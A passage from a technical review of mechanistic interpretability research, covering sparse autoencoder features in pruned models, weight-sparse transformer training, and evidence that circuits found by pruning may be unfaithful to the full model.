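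Suppose the reconstruction alone causes a divergence of 0.690, and leaving out a feature adds 0.005 if it is well matched and 0.010 if it is not. The badly matched features then have twice the effect, but the totals are 0.695 and 0.700, which differ by less than 1%. Subtracting the divergence of the complete reconstruction would reveal the difference. Borobia and colleagues do not report doing this, so their result is not evidence that survival and causal effect are unrelated.

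Their interpretation of the drop in Gemma 3 from 0.695 to 0.268 has the same flaw. They take the drop as a sign that the pruned model spreads information over more features and depends less on each one. It could equally mean that the damaged model's predictions respond less to any change in this layer, including the SAE's reconstruction error.

Some evidence from dense models suggests that reproducible features matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues removed sets of features that reappeared across seeds and, separately, sets of features that did not. They removed four times as many of the non-reproducible features to make up for their lower activity. Removing the reproducible features still damaged both the reconstruction and the predictions much more. A test of this kind can therefore detect differences between groups of features, although reappearing under a new seed is not the same as surviving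 pruning.

A high cosine similarity between two matched features does not show that they have the same effect on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that studies also report how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the output. The study of pruned models does not report this number.

### Whether the pruned model's features are clearer

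Pruning may make features simpler, judging by one result from Gemma 3. The new SAEs left 36.7% of the variance unexplained in the dense model but only 24.1% after Wanda had removed 60% of the weights. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning removes redundant capacity and so simplifies the geometry of the activations.

Over the same range, perplexity rose from 64 to 110,751. This collapse may explain why reconstruction became easier, since a model that has lost most of its ability to tell texts apart may produce only a few kinds of activation, which an SAE can easily reproduce. Llama 3.2 still partly worked after Wanda had removed half of its weights, with a perplexity of 53, and its unexplained share rose slightly, from 35.6% to 37.6%.

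Even in a model that pruning has not damaged, better reconstruction would not prove that features are clearer. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them frequent ones. The fourth, which kept a fixed number of features active on each token as the SAEs in the pruning study did, recovered 43%.

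Agreement between seeds is better evidence about the pruned models, because it does not depend on a shared starting point. In Gemma 3, 2.7% of features matched across seeds in the dense model and 2.1% after magnitude pruning to 60% sparsity. In Llama 3.2, the share fell from 2.3% to 1.1% after magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity. The share rose only under light pruning with Wanda, reaching 3.5% at 20% sparsity in Gemma 3, but perplexity had already more than quadrupled. If pruning left a simpler set of features that every SAE could find, these rates should have risen clearly.

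Borobia and colleagues did not test whether people or another language model could explain the pruned models' features more easily than the dense models' features. Such a test would need a control with random features. When Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on real language models, those whose directions or activation patterns stayed at or near random values scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90.

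## Language models trained with few nonzero weights

Weight-sparse training limits a model's connections while its features are still forming, unlike pruning a finished model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI report circuits about 16 times smaller than those in comparable dense models, and traced a few of these circuits to individual weights.

### The training procedure

They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code written by GPT-4 models. Most had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, or channels. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They lowered the number of weights they kept during training until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Every matrix kept the same share of its weights, and the optimiser also updated the weights at zero.

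Suppose a matrix keeps only its two largest weights by magnitude, and an update leaves its four weights at 0.50, −0.21, 0.20 and 0.03. The last two are set to zero. Because the third weight starts the next step from zero, it can become nonzero again only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than the second, or if the second shrinks. This may be one reason Gao and colleagues believe their method explores different patterns of connections inefficiently.

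They also raise the learning rate as the number of connections falls, in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, so the rate doubles when a quarter of the connections are left. Without this adjustment, gradually tightening the limit brought no benefit.

The models differ from GPT-2 in other ways that may affect interpretability. Each neuron or attention channel keeps at least four nonzero weights, which prevents some units from going dead but may also keep irrelevant ones alive. A dense table, exempt from the limit on nonzero weights, adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow each other. Attention heads have only 16 channels each, which seemed to make them more monosemantic, though Gao and colleagues call the evidence for this anecdotal.

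### Sparse weights or sparse activations

The models also limit activations to one in four, so either constraint could be responsible for the smaller circuits. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues varied one quantity at a time and held the others constant:

| Change | Effect on circuits and pretraining loss |
|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights | smaller circuits, but higher loss |
| More weights in total | a better trade-off between the two |
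| Fewer active units | a better trade-off at first, then a worse one |

Mild activation sparsity therefore helps when added to weight sparsity, but strong activation sparsity does harm. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse weights let them leave more units active without the features becoming polysemantic. These results suggest that both constraints contribute to the 16-fold reduction, but not how much each contributes.

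Activation sparsity alone can also yield compact, readable circuits. Korznikov and colleagues report such circuits in their children's-story model, which has sparse activations but no limit on its weights. They also found that moderately widening a model can offset the performance lost to extreme activation sparsity.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes how an earlier constraint on activations failed. The activation function SoLU makes the most active units in a layer suppress the rest, but the suppressed units stayed polysemantic, and a later normalisation step could amplify their small activations again. Barez and colleagues see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, as weight-sparse training does.

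According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post from Gao's team, another advantage of sparse weights is that they guarantee that few units interact and that there are no "interference weights", which are connections that exist only because features overlap. Constraining activations does not guarantee this.

### How to measure the size of a circuit

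To compare circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one task, a variable holds either a set or a string, and the model must predict whether ".add" or "+=" follows its name. The set and string versions of the code differ only in the line that creates the variable.

A node in these circuits is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest feed-forward circuit, in which a neuron reads one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

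Gao and colleagues find a circuit by training an on-off switch for each node. Each switch depends on a number between −1 and 1, and the node is on when the number is positive. Gradient descent can't use the slope of such a switch, so they substitute the slope of a smooth curve when they calculate gradients.

They aim for a task loss of 0.15, about what a model would score by giving the correct token a probability of 86% every time. For each model and task, they run 256 pruning jobs with different settings, because the first attempts usually give poor results. They then count the edges and take the geometric mean over the tasks, so that one large circuit doesn't dominate. For circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, whereas the ordinary average is 505.

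Comparing circuits by their number of edges favours sparse models even if their circuits have just as many nodes. Suppose two neighbouring layers each contribute ten nodes to a circuit. In a dense model, 100 weights connect these nodes. In a sparse model where each node connects to only two in the other layer, 20 weights do. The sparse circuit has a fifth as many edges, but its nodes could respond to the same features as those in the dense circuit.

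This is unlikely to explain the whole reduction. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead and still usually found smaller circuits in weight-sparse models, but questioned whether those circuits are faithful.

### Capability against circuit size

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many edges at every task loss they tried. Matching the pretraining loss matters because a weak model might have small circuits simply by computing less.

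Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size shrinks the circuits further but raises the pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss. If a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has 10,000 nonzero weights, each row has ten on average. In a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, the same 10,000 weights average five per row and have four times as many possible positions. This agrees with the earlier argument that a wider network can separate features without using more connections.

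This improvement has limits. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so improving a model this way did not necessarily make it easier to analyse.

Smaller circuits did not always have simpler activations. To test whether a node's exact strength matters, Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values and trained the circuit to compensate. If the circuit still works, explaining a node only requires explaining when it is on. This often worked, and it worked better in larger models with the same number of nonzero weights. At a fixed model size, allowing more nonzero weights generally helped too, even though it made the circuits larger.

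### Closing a string

The clearest circuit predicts whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It uses an attention head, in which each earlier token supplies a key and a value, and the current token supplies a query. The head multiplies the query by each key to get a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages the values using those shares.

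The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark. A second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In a later attention head, the first neuron provides the key and the second provides the value. The head attends to the opening mark, copies its type to the last token and raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

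Suppose the score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens. The opening mark's share of the attention is e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or about 94%. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about +0.94 or −0.94, almost regardless of the words in between.

In this account, the query is always the same positive number. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing the query with a constant on all the pretraining text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so a constant reproduces most of the query's effect on the loss.

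The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may matter for other text, so explaining the circuit does not fully explain what these neurons and channels do. One node did keep its meaning throughout the pretraining text. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this node as a good example.

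### Counting brackets

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its first attention head attends almost equally to all tokens, so it averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A second head predicts two closing brackets if this average exceeds a threshold.

An average is an unreliable way to count. Suppose the signal is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.07:

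| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | one closing bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | two closing brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one closing bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | two closing brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both errors in the complete model. Long nested lists led it to predict a single bracket, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment led it to predict two brackets for a flat list. This is stronger evidence than success on the original task, because they had used the circuit to predict these mistakes on inputs they had not used to find it.

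Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists. Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness is not unique to sparse models. Dense models may average brackets too, but long lists could also be harder for a model that counts in some other way. The stray-bracket error is more specific to the proposed mechanism.

The simplified circuit has only seven nodes and four edges, partly because Gao and colleagues removed redundant parts by hand. For example, a second attention layer wrote much the same signal as the first. Replacing its output with a scaled copy of the first layer's output raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, while removing it raised the loss by 0.004. They then dropped the second layer from the circuit and scaled up the first to compensate.

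Tracing this circuit without knowing the task would be much harder than the drawing suggests. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

A third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and a later head uses the name to find that place. Gao and colleagues only partly understand this circuit. They chose all three circuits for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each, so the examples probably show the method at its best.

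### Whether the circuits are sufficient and necessary

A circuit is sufficient if it can still do the task when every other node is fixed at its average. The pruning procedure ensures this by searching for nodes that reach the target loss. A circuit is necessary if the full model fails without it. Gao and colleagues tested this separately by disabling only the circuit's nodes, and the loss on the tasks rose sharply.

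Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing the same number of randomly chosen parts. Removing any set of highly active nodes might harm the model, so the comparison would help show how much of the damage is specific to the circuit.

Gao and colleagues replace a node's activation with its average over all the pretraining text. They could instead have used its activation on the paired example, which has the other correct answer. But in the set-or-string task both examples in a pair contain the same variable name, so a node that carries the name would keep its value and appear unnecessary, although the model needs it to find the variable.

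Replacing each node outside the circuit with its average value can still make the test too easy. Suppose one of these nodes is +2 on half of all texts and −2 on the other half. Its average is 0, so using the average removes its influence. Using its values from random texts would add +2 or −2 to the circuit's input, and the circuit might fail. Gao and colleagues report that this stricter test was much harder to pass, and they acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful.

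### What sparse training costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On the H100 processor, the circuits built for such blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can perform about 60 trillion. Training also needs gradients for weights that are currently zero, to determine which ones should become nonzero again.

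Gao and colleagues expect some improvements but do not think scattered weights can ever be as efficient as dense ones. They conclude that the method cannot produce the most capable models or fully explain existing ones. The evidence comes from small models trained on one programming language, and some nodes in their circuits remain polysemantic.

In their short post, Gao's team describe having to train a special model as a downside, which they accept because it gives clean circuits. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests making such training more efficient or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

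### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues made an initial attempt at the second approach by training a sparse model to work alongside a dense one. Before each attention or feed-forward layer, a pair of small translators called a bridge converts activations between the two models.

Training aims to make these translations accurate and to make hybrids of the two models match the predictions of the dense model alone. A hybrid might start in the dense model, cross a bridge and finish in the sparse one. A four-layer model has eight places to choose between dense and sparse computation, so 2⁸ = 256 hybrids are possible. Gao and colleagues train only on those that switch once.

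They then use the sparse model to change the dense one. Suppose a node in the sparse model has activation a on the current text and a′ on a similar text with the other kind of quotation mark. The bridge assigns this node a direction d in the dense model, and the change to the dense activations is

Δh = s(a′ − a)d

where s sets the strength, from 0 for no change to 1 for the full change. With text in double quotation marks, this sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark. In a second task, the dense model had to predict a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". Changing a node that responds to the start of the line made the colon more likely after "return True", though less strongly.

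These experiments show that a node in the sparse model can help identify a useful direction in the dense one, but not that both models reach their answers through the same circuit. Subtracting the dense model's activations on one text from its activations on the other might give a similar direction without any sparse model. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

### Whether single weights can be explained

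Circuit size is weak evidence of whether a weight has the same role outside the chosen task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study when each nonzero weight matters across ordinary text. They set one weight to zero, find the positions where the predictions change most, and give the surrounding words to a language model. The language model then writes a short Python test that should be true wherever the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

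To score a description, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the description is true:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They also calculate the inverse, which is the same quantity with the weight restored only where the description is false. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. Restoring the weight only where the description is true lowers the loss to 2.001, and restoring it only where the description is false lowers it to 2.008. Recovery is then 0.9 and the inverse is 0.2, so the score is 0.8.

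A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. The second rule excludes descriptions that cover nearly everything. A random description that is true at 30% of positions would recover about 30% of the effect and score about 0.3, so with the limit at half, a random description should score at most about 0.5.

The language model writes 100 candidates for each weight, and some may fit the sample text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore test the best candidate on new text. Their strictest standard uses ten new samples and requires a high average score that is also reliably better than a random description's. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that pass:

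| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples, strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Published accounts give different figures partly because they draw on different columns. A workshop abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, matching the single new sample. The full paper also reports rates of up to 20–30% against 0–3%, but these cover only weights whose removal has a large effect. The full paper's abstract gives a third range for sparse models, 12–31%, which matches none of the columns above.

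The strict standard makes the contrast clearer. Drori's sparse model passes about twice as often as the dense one on one new sample, and more than six times as often on ten. Scores also vary less with the choice of text in sparse models, where 85–90% of the differences between weights persist across samples, compared with 47% in Pythia-70M.

Other differences between the models complicate the comparison. Some of the gap could come from width, because Drori's dense model has a residual stream 128 channels wide, while the sparse model in Drori's list that best fits the study's figure of 98% sparsity is 1,024 wide. The training data also differ. Gao and colleagues' model was trained on Python code, whose fixed keywords probably suit short tests better than the varied text used to train Pythia-70M.

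Weights in dense models also tend to have smaller effects. Very few weights in Drori's dense model were in the high-impact group, and none of those sampled from Pythia-70M were. The 0–3% figure is therefore based on few weights. A dense model's behavior may come from many small contributions that descriptions of single weights cannot capture, even if some combination of those weights has a simple role.

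The absolute percentages also depend on the method. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The kinds of tests permitted also matter. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best test that used only the current token scored −0.98, while a test that could also use a few earlier tokens scored 0.83.

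Explaining a weight does not show that the unit it connects to is monosemantic. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron is most active on verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its incoming weights respond to these verbs, some respond to verbs such as "thought" and lower the activation, and others respond to commas and full stops. These descriptions explain how the neuron becomes selective and when each weight matters, but not what the neuron's output does.

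Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that most parameters in the sparse models have explanations, because a zero weight does nothing. This count is uninformative, since a model with 99% of its weights at zero would count as 99% explained even if nobody could explain any of its nonzero weights.

### Later attempts to extend the method

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) extends weight-sparse training to a new kind of data, Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its models predict the next step of a proof and have about 416 million weights, including zeros. They have the same depth and width as most of Gao and colleagues' models but are much less sparse, with one weight in ten nonzero even in the sparsest model.

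Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite the weights of a trained dense model instead of training a sparse one. They approximate a weight matrix by the product of two sparse matrices. The values passed between these two matrices act as new units, each with few incoming and outgoing connections. For example, if 16 equal weights connect four inputs to four outputs, eight connections can replace them, four into one new unit and four out of it, with exactly the same result.

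Yan and colleagues tested this method on single matrices in models with up to 27 billion weights. They compared it with transcoders, networks trained to imitate a layer through sparse features. Their method matched the transcoders' accuracy with less than 1% of the data and typically needed fewer connections for a circuit of equal quality. In GPT-2 Small they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices at once, but the errors accumulated, so they had to retrain the nonzero values.

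They also trained a weight-sparse model for comparison, without activation sparsity. They report that methods that needed more training data did not consistently give smaller circuits. Exact rewritings with dense factors did not give the same advantage as sparse ones, so sparse connections are important to the result. But the rewritten model computes nearly the same function from the same pretrained weights, so smaller circuits can come from a better description of a dense model, without any change in the features it learned.

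## Whether circuits found by pruning are what the model uses

Gao and colleagues search for circuits by scoring sets of nodes on how well they solve the task and how few nodes they contain. The score doesn't measure whether a set works the way the full model does. Deleting thousands of nodes also changes the model, so the remaining nodes may solve the task by a mechanism that exists only after the deletion.

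### How a search can build a mechanism

Suppose a model has to tell male names from female ones. Let g be 1 for a male name and −1 for a female name, and let three nodes add their values to the output:

- a = 2g
- b = g
- c = −g

The full output is 2g, and it comes entirely from node a because node c always cancels node b. But b alone gives g, which has the right sign for every name. If a later step doubles it, {b} solves the task exactly as well as {a}.

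| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the model without it | Output of the circuit plus c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2g | 0 | g |
| b | g | g | 0 |

Researchers often turn the first two outputs into scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as the share of the full model's performance that the circuit keeps, measured from a baseline in which every node is fixed at its average. Completeness is the same share for the rest of the model when the circuit is disabled. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. If performance is measured by the size of the output, {a} is perfect, while {b} scores ½ on both. This faithfulness score compares only performance, so a circuit can score 1 and still work differently from the model.

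*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "circuit non-uniqueness" for cases where two different circuits both come close enough to the full model's performance. The problem is worst when the circuits share few parts, and {a} and {b} share none.

A real model contains far more possible circuits to search through. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to pick 30 nodes out of 10,000. Nearly all of these sets are useless, but the search only has to find one with a low loss.

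### Masks on random networks

The extreme case is pruning an untrained network. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) describes a classifier of handwritten digits with random weights, which is right about 10% of the time by chance. Deleting a well-chosen set of weights, and leaving the others unchanged, raised its accuracy to nearly 40%. That set was chosen using a trained copy of the network, so it carried over some information from training.

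Other masks come from a direct search, in which the weights stay frozen at random values and training adjusts only which of them to keep. According to *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), an early version of this method reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the paper's own method matched a dense network. *Slot Machines* (2021) reports that subnetworks of a random ResNet-50 have matched a smaller, trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) applies the idea to translation.

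Subnetworks found by masking a random network differ from Frankle and Carbin's winning lottery tickets, which reach their accuracy only after their surviving weights are trained. The weights in a masked random network never change, so all the learning happens in choosing which ones to delete. A mask that solves a task therefore doesn't prove that the network could do the task before it was masked.

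The precedent shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in trained models. A mask over single weights has millions of on/off switches, while Gao and colleagues' search has only one per node, which gives it much less freedom. But a trained model gives the search more useful nodes to choose from, such as those that already respond to names or quotation marks.

### Jacob Drori's replication

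In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori looked for such invented mechanisms in weight-sparse models. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on simple stories, and searched them for circuits that do three tasks:

- choose "he" or "she" after "when leo ran to the beach,"
- choose "him" or "her" after "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the pronoun refers to the first name
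- choose a full stop or a question mark at the end of a short sentence.

On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. The comparison is rough because the number of nonzero weights varied between models, from 0.5 to 1.4 million. The circuits looked interpretable, but four tests suggested that they did not show how the model works.

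Drori tested a nonsense version of the first task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, so the circuit gave the correct word a probability of about 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes at a similar loss. The model may normally use part of the nonsense circuit, because any solution has to detect the name's gender and the model already does this to predict pronouns. The search presumably created the link from gender to "is" and "when". The difference in node count shows that circuit size is somewhat informative, but finding a 30-node circuit would be weak evidence that a model does a task at all.

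**Missing attention patterns.** In the original model, one attention head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The search deleted all of that head's query and key nodes, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the value nodes it kept are strongly active on names and almost inactive on other words. For example, suppose the value is 1 on the name and 0 on six other words, and the original head puts 90% of its attention on the name. The original head then outputs 0.9, while the pruned head outputs 1/7, or about 0.14, which is weaker but has the right sign. Drori argues that the original model could not have used this mechanism, presumably because its other value nodes would have brought in information from the other words.

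Some nodes behaved differently in the pruned circuit than in the original model. One was positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names in the circuit. This is the mildest case, since subtracting a constant on all names would turn 1 for male names and 0 for female names into 0 and −1, preserving the difference between them. Two other nodes changed more. In the circuit for "him" and "her", one node's activation on the last word depended on the gender of the first name, but in the original model it did not. The other separated questions from statements only after pruning. Naming these nodes from their behaviour in the circuit would misdescribe their role in the original model.

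A circuit found by pruning can fail on prompts where the full model succeeds. For the "him" or "her" task, Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by using the gender of the first name, which is correct, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. Drori ran the search 100 times on one model with different random starts, and 77 runs met the loss target of 0.15. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones. Many of the 77 circuits scored close to zero on the same-gender prompts, so they had used the second name.

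This last result is the most damaging, because the circuits make wrong predictions about the model's behaviour. The variation between runs is also a problem, since someone who ran the search only once would not know which kind of circuit it had found.

### How normalisation amplifies a weak signal

Layer normalisation rescales each token's activations to a standard size. Suppose ten nodes each write 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 5, and the activations have a typical size of 10. After normalisation the signal is 5/10 = 0.5. If pruning keeps only one of these nodes and shrinks the typical size to 1, the signal is 0.5/1 = 0.5, so one node now produces the same signal that ten did before. Drori found that pruning did shrink the activations before the final normalisation.

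Amplification could also explain the circuits that use the second name. The model's averages would fit a mixture of both rules, in which a score s gives the right pronoun a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose the first name contributes 1.77 to the score and the second-name rule contributes 0.32 when it is right and −0.32 when it is wrong:

- With opposite genders, the score is 2.09 and the probability is 0.89.
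- With the same gender, the score is 1.45 and the probability is 0.81.

A circuit with only the second-name rule would give a probability of 0.58 on opposite-gender prompts, which misses the loss target. Amplifying the circuit six times would raise its score to 1.92 and its probability to 0.87, which meets the target, but its probability on same-gender prompts would fall to 0.13. The circuit would be a real but minor part of the model, and amplification would make it look like the whole mechanism.

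To prevent the amplification, Drori recorded the original model's rescaling factors and used them in the pruned model. In the example with ten nodes, the single node's signal would then be 0.5/10 = 0.05. Using the recorded factors made circuits much larger at the same loss. In the model with 3,072 channels, the circuits for "him" and "her" generalised better to same-gender prompts. In the model with 1,024 channels, they generalised worse, which surprised Drori. One possible reason is that all 100 runs for a model shared settings from a single tuning process, which may have been lucky for one model and unlucky for the other.

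Gao and colleagues' procedure may also amplify the circuit's output. After the search, they fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's final scores because these are often poorly calibrated. They write that it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

### What replaces a deleted node

A deleted node still needs some value, and that value can determine which circuit the search finds. Gao and colleagues use the node's average, while Drori mostly used zero because it usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on Drori's post, however, reported getting smaller circuits with averages.

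Using averages would not expose the false circuit in the three-node example. If male and female names are equally common, every node averages zero, so the two methods give the same result.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a node with whichever constant gives the lowest expected loss, so that a node doesn't look important merely because its replacement was bad. The method produces smaller circuits with lower loss, but Drori's results show why smaller size and lower loss are not enough to call the circuits more faithful.

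In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers ablate. Their post on the study adds that two well-known circuits in ordinary language models are much less faithful than reported when tested more precisely. One of them is for indirect object identification, the task that Drori simplified. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from the full model, and the same two circuits failed to match it. Ordinary models therefore have this problem as well as weight-sparse ones.

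### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues concede that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence will require some variant of causal scrubbing. Chan and colleagues proposed this method in 2022. A researcher first states what each node means and which nodes are irrelevant, then tests both claims by swapping activations between texts:

- If two activations of a node supposedly mean the same thing, exchanging them must not affect performance.
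- If a node is supposedly irrelevant, replacing its activation with one from any other text must not affect performance.

For example, a researcher might claim that a node is positive exactly when the text is inside a double-quoted string, and that only the sign matters. If the node's value is 3 on one such text and 0.5 on another, replacing the 3 with 0.5 should not change the circuit's output. If a later node responds only to values above 1, the swap does change the output, and the explanation is incomplete.

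The second condition rules out the false circuit {b} in the three-node example. If the circuit is {b}, a and c take their values from another text whose name has gender g′. The output is then g + 2g′ − g′ = g + g′, which is zero when the genders differ. If the circuit is {a}, the replaced b and c cancel, and the output stays at 2g.

Gao and colleagues report that their models satisfy the first condition for some tasks but far from all. The second condition is the stricter test mentioned earlier, which they found hard to pass. They think using averages instead does little harm. Averages may push a model into states it never normally reaches, but Gao and colleagues argue that this should hurt performance much more often than help it.

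That argument would be convincing if the circuit were chosen before the test, but the search compares many sets of nodes and keeps those that perform well, so it can select the rare cases in which an unnatural state helps. Their other safeguard, disabling the circuit inside the full model, is better at detecting an invented circuit. In the three-node example, disabling b leaves an output of g, and the model still works. The safeguard is weaker against nodes that change roles, because a node can be essential to the model for a different reason than the circuit suggests.

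Drori considers causal scrubbing promising but possibly too strict. Drori also tried a simpler measure, the share of the model's most important nodes that the circuit includes. All circuits scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes seemed only to keep activations in their normal range, so Drori did not trust this measure either.

### Ablating at random or against the circuit

A commenter on Drori's post had seen similar problems and blamed them on deleting everything outside the circuit at once. Some of the deleted nodes may matter to the model but cancel out in a way that gives the right answer. The commenter proposed deleting only some of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the choice with the highest loss.

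In the three-node example, there are four ways to restore or delete the two nodes outside a circuit. If the circuit is {a}, the output has the right sign in all four. If it is {b}, restoring only c makes the output zero. Random choices would reveal this a quarter of the time, while an adversary would search for it directly. An unrestricted adversary could also break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise, so the commenter's group restricts it to one set of deletions for a whole batch of texts.

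Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* applies the idea to the weights of a small dense language model. It splits the weights into simple components that should preserve the model's behaviour even when an adversary chooses which unneeded components to remove. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a post announcing the work, the adversary seemed important for identifying which components caused an output. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt most other methods of finding subnetworks, though evidence from one small model may not apply equally to every method.

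### Simplified models that generalise differently

Failures like Drori's on same-gender prompts also occur when no nodes are deleted. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified how the second layer's attention head represents its queries and keys, for example by projecting them onto a few main directions.

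The simplified model, with only four directions left, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. The main directions captured coarse properties, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but not the finer ones that the original used to generalise.

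A simplified model can also generalise better than the original. Replacing the head's spread of attention with full attention to the highest-scoring bracket gave slightly higher accuracy than the original at greater depths, so someone who relied on the simplified model would overestimate how well the original generalises.

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models on Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The difference was largest for predictions that depend on precise context, such as repeating an earlier variable name. When they simplified one head, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. However, the match was not clearly worse on Java code nested more deeply than the training code, so simplifications do not fail on every new kind of input.

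These experiments used dense models and a different kind of simplification, but they have the same weakness as a circuit search. The researcher fits the simplification to a sample of texts, and the sample may not include the cases where an important part of the mechanism matters.

### Sparse models under stricter tests

Drori says that the results count against the pruning method and have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. That is fair, but most evidence for such training comes from the same kind of pruning, including the 16-fold reduction in circuit size. If pruning can more easily produce a small but unfaithful circuit in a sparse model than in a dense one, part of that reduction could be an artefact. Drori proposes comparing sparse and dense models again, using a search that rewards faithfulness. Apart from Gao and colleagues' early trials, there seem to be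 no published tests of weight-sparse models using causal scrubbing or adversarial ablation.

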